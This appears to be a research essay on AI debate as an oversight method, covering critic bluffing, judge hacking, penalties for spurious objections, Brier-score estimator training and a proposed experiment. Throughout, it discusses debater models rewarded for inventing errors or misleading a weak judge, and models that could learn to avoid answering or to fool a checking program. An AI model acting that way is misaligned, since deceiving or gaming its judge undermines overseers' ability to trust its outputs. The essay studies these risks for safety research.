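Brown-Cohen and Kenton discard Bob after training and keep only Alice's first answer, so they mostly don't mind what Bob says as long as it leads Alice to answer correctly. They compare him to a defence lawyer who makes the strongest case whether or not the client is guilty, and accept that he may lie. On this view, a judge who rejects a correct solution over a missing step is tolerable, because Alice learns to present an overwhelmingly convincing solution.

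The July project partly supports this view, since its proposer improved while the judge rejected more correct solutions. But a harsh standard can teach Alice to give the wrong answer if it deducts more points from correct attempts than from wrong ones. In the earlier example, a correct attempt earned 30 points on average and a wrong one 5. If the correct attempt relies on twelve unsupported claims and the wrong one on two, a penalty of three points per claim changes these scores to −6 and −1, so training favours the wrong attempt. This problem is unlikely to show up in competition mathematics, because correct answers there usually have short proofs.

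If no attempt at a problem can satisfy the judge, every attempt gets zero reward and the model learns nothing from that problem. So it will improve mainly on questions whose answers it can prove.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton think debate's main benefit is catching bad behaviour that training would otherwise reward, because a model rewarded for it might behave badly elsewhere. But Bob is rewarded for bluffing, and because Alice is the same model, the bluffing could spread to her answers. The mathematics results show no sign that it did. Even when Kenton and colleagues told both players to mislead the weak judge, Alice's accuracy peaked at about the usual level while Bob kept inventing errors. These results don't show whether Alice would be honest on questions with no answer key.

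Brown-Cohen and Kenton also suggest sometimes running the full debate after training, to catch misbehaviour by a deployed model. Bob's honesty would then matter, because someone would have to decide whether his objection was real. The case for tolerating his lies is reasonable for the mathematics experiments but weak for this use.

### Penalizing spurious objections

The July team suggested penalizing the critic heavily whenever the proposer can show that a critique is spurious. They had not tried this, and no published experiment appears to have tested it since.

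Such a penalty would be a stake on the objection, and its effect would depend on how often each side can persuade the judge. Suppose Bob gains one point if the judge rejects the solution and loses L points if Alice shows that his critique is spurious. If a bluff succeeds 60% of the time and Alice exposes it the other 40%, his average gain from bluffing is

0.6 − 0.4L,

which is negative when L is above 1.5. Alice may also persuade the judge that a true critique is spurious. If she manages this 10% of the time, a true critique is worth making as long as L is below 9. Any penalty between 1.5 and 9 therefore deters bluffs without deterring true critiques.

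Training can change both limits. If Bob's bluffs start succeeding 80% of the time, L must be above 4 to deter them. If Alice learns to discredit a quarter of true critiques, L must be below 3 for honest criticism to be worthwhile. If both happen, no fixed penalty can meet both conditions. The designer would have to keep measuring these rates during training, or have something other than the debate judge decide which critiques are spurious.

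Kenton and colleagues ran one experiment that used the answer key to remove this difficulty. They stopped training Alice and rewarded Bob only when the judge reached the correct verdict, so Bob earned nothing for a bluff that made the judge reject a correct answer. His reward rose only slowly. When he just had to say whether Alice was right, he learned to do so reasonably well, so he could often recognize the correct verdict but had trouble persuading the judge, possibly because the judge was stubborn or inconsistent.

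This suggests that penalizing spurious objections might make the critic more honest without making the judge much more accurate. The evidence is indirect, because Bob's reward depended on the final verdict and not on whether his objection was sound.

### Choosing among many critiques

Researchers can study some of the effects of training without actually training a model, by having it make many attempts and keeping the ones the judge prefers. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, did this with 50 solutions to each question, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, this took about 52,500 responses and $500 per question.

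Suppose the judge's scores rank N attempts from 1, the worst, to N, the best. If a debater draws n of them at random, with repeats allowed, and submits the best one drawn, the chance of submitting the attempt with rank r is

(r/N)^n − ((r − 1)/N)^n.

With N = 50 and n = 10, the top attempt has an 18% chance of being chosen, compared with 2% for a single random draw. Raising n shows the effect of optimizing one debater more strongly for the judge's approval.

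The experiments covered 28 questions on programming, grid puzzles and formal proofs in Lean. The main judge, Qwen3.6-35B, gave a one-word verdict. Without a critic, choosing the solutions the judge preferred raised accuracy on the puzzles by about 20 points but lowered it on the programming problems. Adding a critic reduced judge hacking on the programming problems and the Lean proofs. Choosing the most damaging critiques instead of using ordinary ones made almost no difference on average. Letting the solver reply helped on the programming problems and puzzles but reduced accuracy on the Lean proofs.

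The critic's prompt required it to attack every solution and never concede. The scoring had no separate penalty for unsupported objections, and one critique shows why such a penalty would need care. The program it criticized calculates the average number of steps a random walk takes to visit every point of a network. For a walk that starts in the middle of three points in a row, the program gives six. The correct answer is five, because the first step reaches one end and reaching the other takes four more steps on average.

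An ordinary critique also gave six as the answer for this case, and the judge put the program's chance of being correct at 59%. A stronger critique gave the answer as four, and the judge's estimate fell to zero. Arcadia Alignment presents the second critique as a successful counterexample. The case does show that the program is wrong, but four is also the wrong answer. A judge who refuted every false subclaim would have penalized the more useful critic.

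In another example, a program was wrong, but even the strongest critique contained no input on which the program failed. The critic said that the program's search method could miss the cheapest option, tried a few cases in which the method found it, and insisted that the program would fail on others. A penalty for unsupported objections would have taught the critic to withhold this correct verdict.

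These results seem to conflict with the preliminary finding of Kenton and colleagues that an untrained critic is no better than none. The difference may come from how strongly the solver is optimized to win. Choosing the best of several existing attempts is much milder optimization than reinforcement learning, which can teach a solver one trick that works on every question. Kenton and colleagues found that skill at convincing the judge carried over to new problems more easily than skill at mathematics. An untrained critic may cope with the milder optimization but fail against a solver that has learned such a trick.

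### A scoring rule that taught very little

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained models to play the prover-estimator game, in which an estimator assigns probabilities to subclaims and a prover picks one that the estimator may have got wrong. They used small Llama models, mainly one with a billion parameters, and questions about long stories. Larger models checked the final subclaims.

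The estimator's penalty for each subclaim was its Brier score,

(y − p)²,

where p is the probability it gives and y is 1 if the subclaim is true and 0 if it is false. This is a proper scoring rule, so it favours honest estimates. Even so, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60% with no clear improvement. The prover hardly moved from its starting behaviour, and its average reward stayed mostly negative. Models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters also failed to learn reliably.

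One reason may be that honest estimates lowered the estimator's penalty very little. Suppose 60% of subclaims are true and the estimator can't distinguish them from the false ones. If it always outputs 60%, its average penalty is 0.24. If it always outputs 50%, the penalty is 0.25. A few wrong labels can easily hide a difference of 0.01.

Guan and Hou argue that the failure reflects a mismatch between the game's incentives and what reinforcement learning can teach, not just the size of their models. Their evidence is weak because the models could barely play the game. In a sample debate, the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and the estimator stayed close to 50% even though it had access to the whole story. Guan and Hou also acknowledge that they did not measure obfuscation and used only shallow debates.

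In their untrained comparison, some debates appeared to have a perfect Brier score of zero because the estimator had failed to give a valid probability, so there was no penalty to calculate. If a training reward had the same gap, a model could learn to avoid answering. The DeepMind debaters had less opportunity to do this because a response without a valid reasoning format received −1.

### The missing experiment

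No published experiment appears to have varied only the penalty on unverified claims. The simplest such experiment would repeat the DeepMind training with three versions of the instruction about advanced theorems. The judge would apply no penalty for unproved theorems in the first version, give them no weight in the second, and reject any solution that uses one in the third. Some of the problems would need to be ones whose best solutions use such theorems, because otherwise the strictest version would look harmless.

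A fuller test needs claims that look the same to the judge but whose truth the researchers know. For a judge with little time and no computer, these could be:

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| The judge can check | 17 × 23 = 391 | 17 × 23 = 381 |
| The judge cannot check | There are 41,538 primes below 500,000 | There are 41,558 primes below 500,000 |

Both debaters would receive the prime count from a program that the judge cannot use. Some questions should have a correct answer that depends on a claim in the bottom row, such as one about whether there are more than 41,550 primes below 500,000, while others should be answerable using only claims like those in the top row.

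The researchers would then train debaters under four rules:

- no penalty
- a charge for every unverified claim
- a stake on every claim
- a charge for every word

The last rule is a control, because penalizing claims also encourages shorter arguments. If this rule has the same effect as the penalty on unverified claims, the benefit probably comes from brevity. A separate program should divide the arguments into claims before the judge scores them, so that debaters can't avoid the penalty by packing several claims into one sentence. People should check a sample of the program's output in case the debaters learn to fool it.

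The main result would be how often each of the four kinds of claim appears as training goes on. A useful penalty would reduce false claims in the bottom row much more than true ones. If both became rarer at the same rate, the debaters would only have learned to avoid claims the judge can't check. The researchers should also report accuracy separately for the two groups of questions, along with how often the judge rejects correct answers. They could then give the finished debates to a second judge who has the program, and count how many penalties fell on true claims.

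The test would need about 7,500 separate questions under each rule to detect a two-point difference in accuracy around 74% by the usual statistical standards. The researchers could use fewer if they tested every rule on the same questions, but they would still need several training runs per rule because runs differ by chance.

On some questions, neither debater should receive the program's output. Otherwise Bob could always recognize a false prime count, and the experiment would leave out obfuscated arguments.
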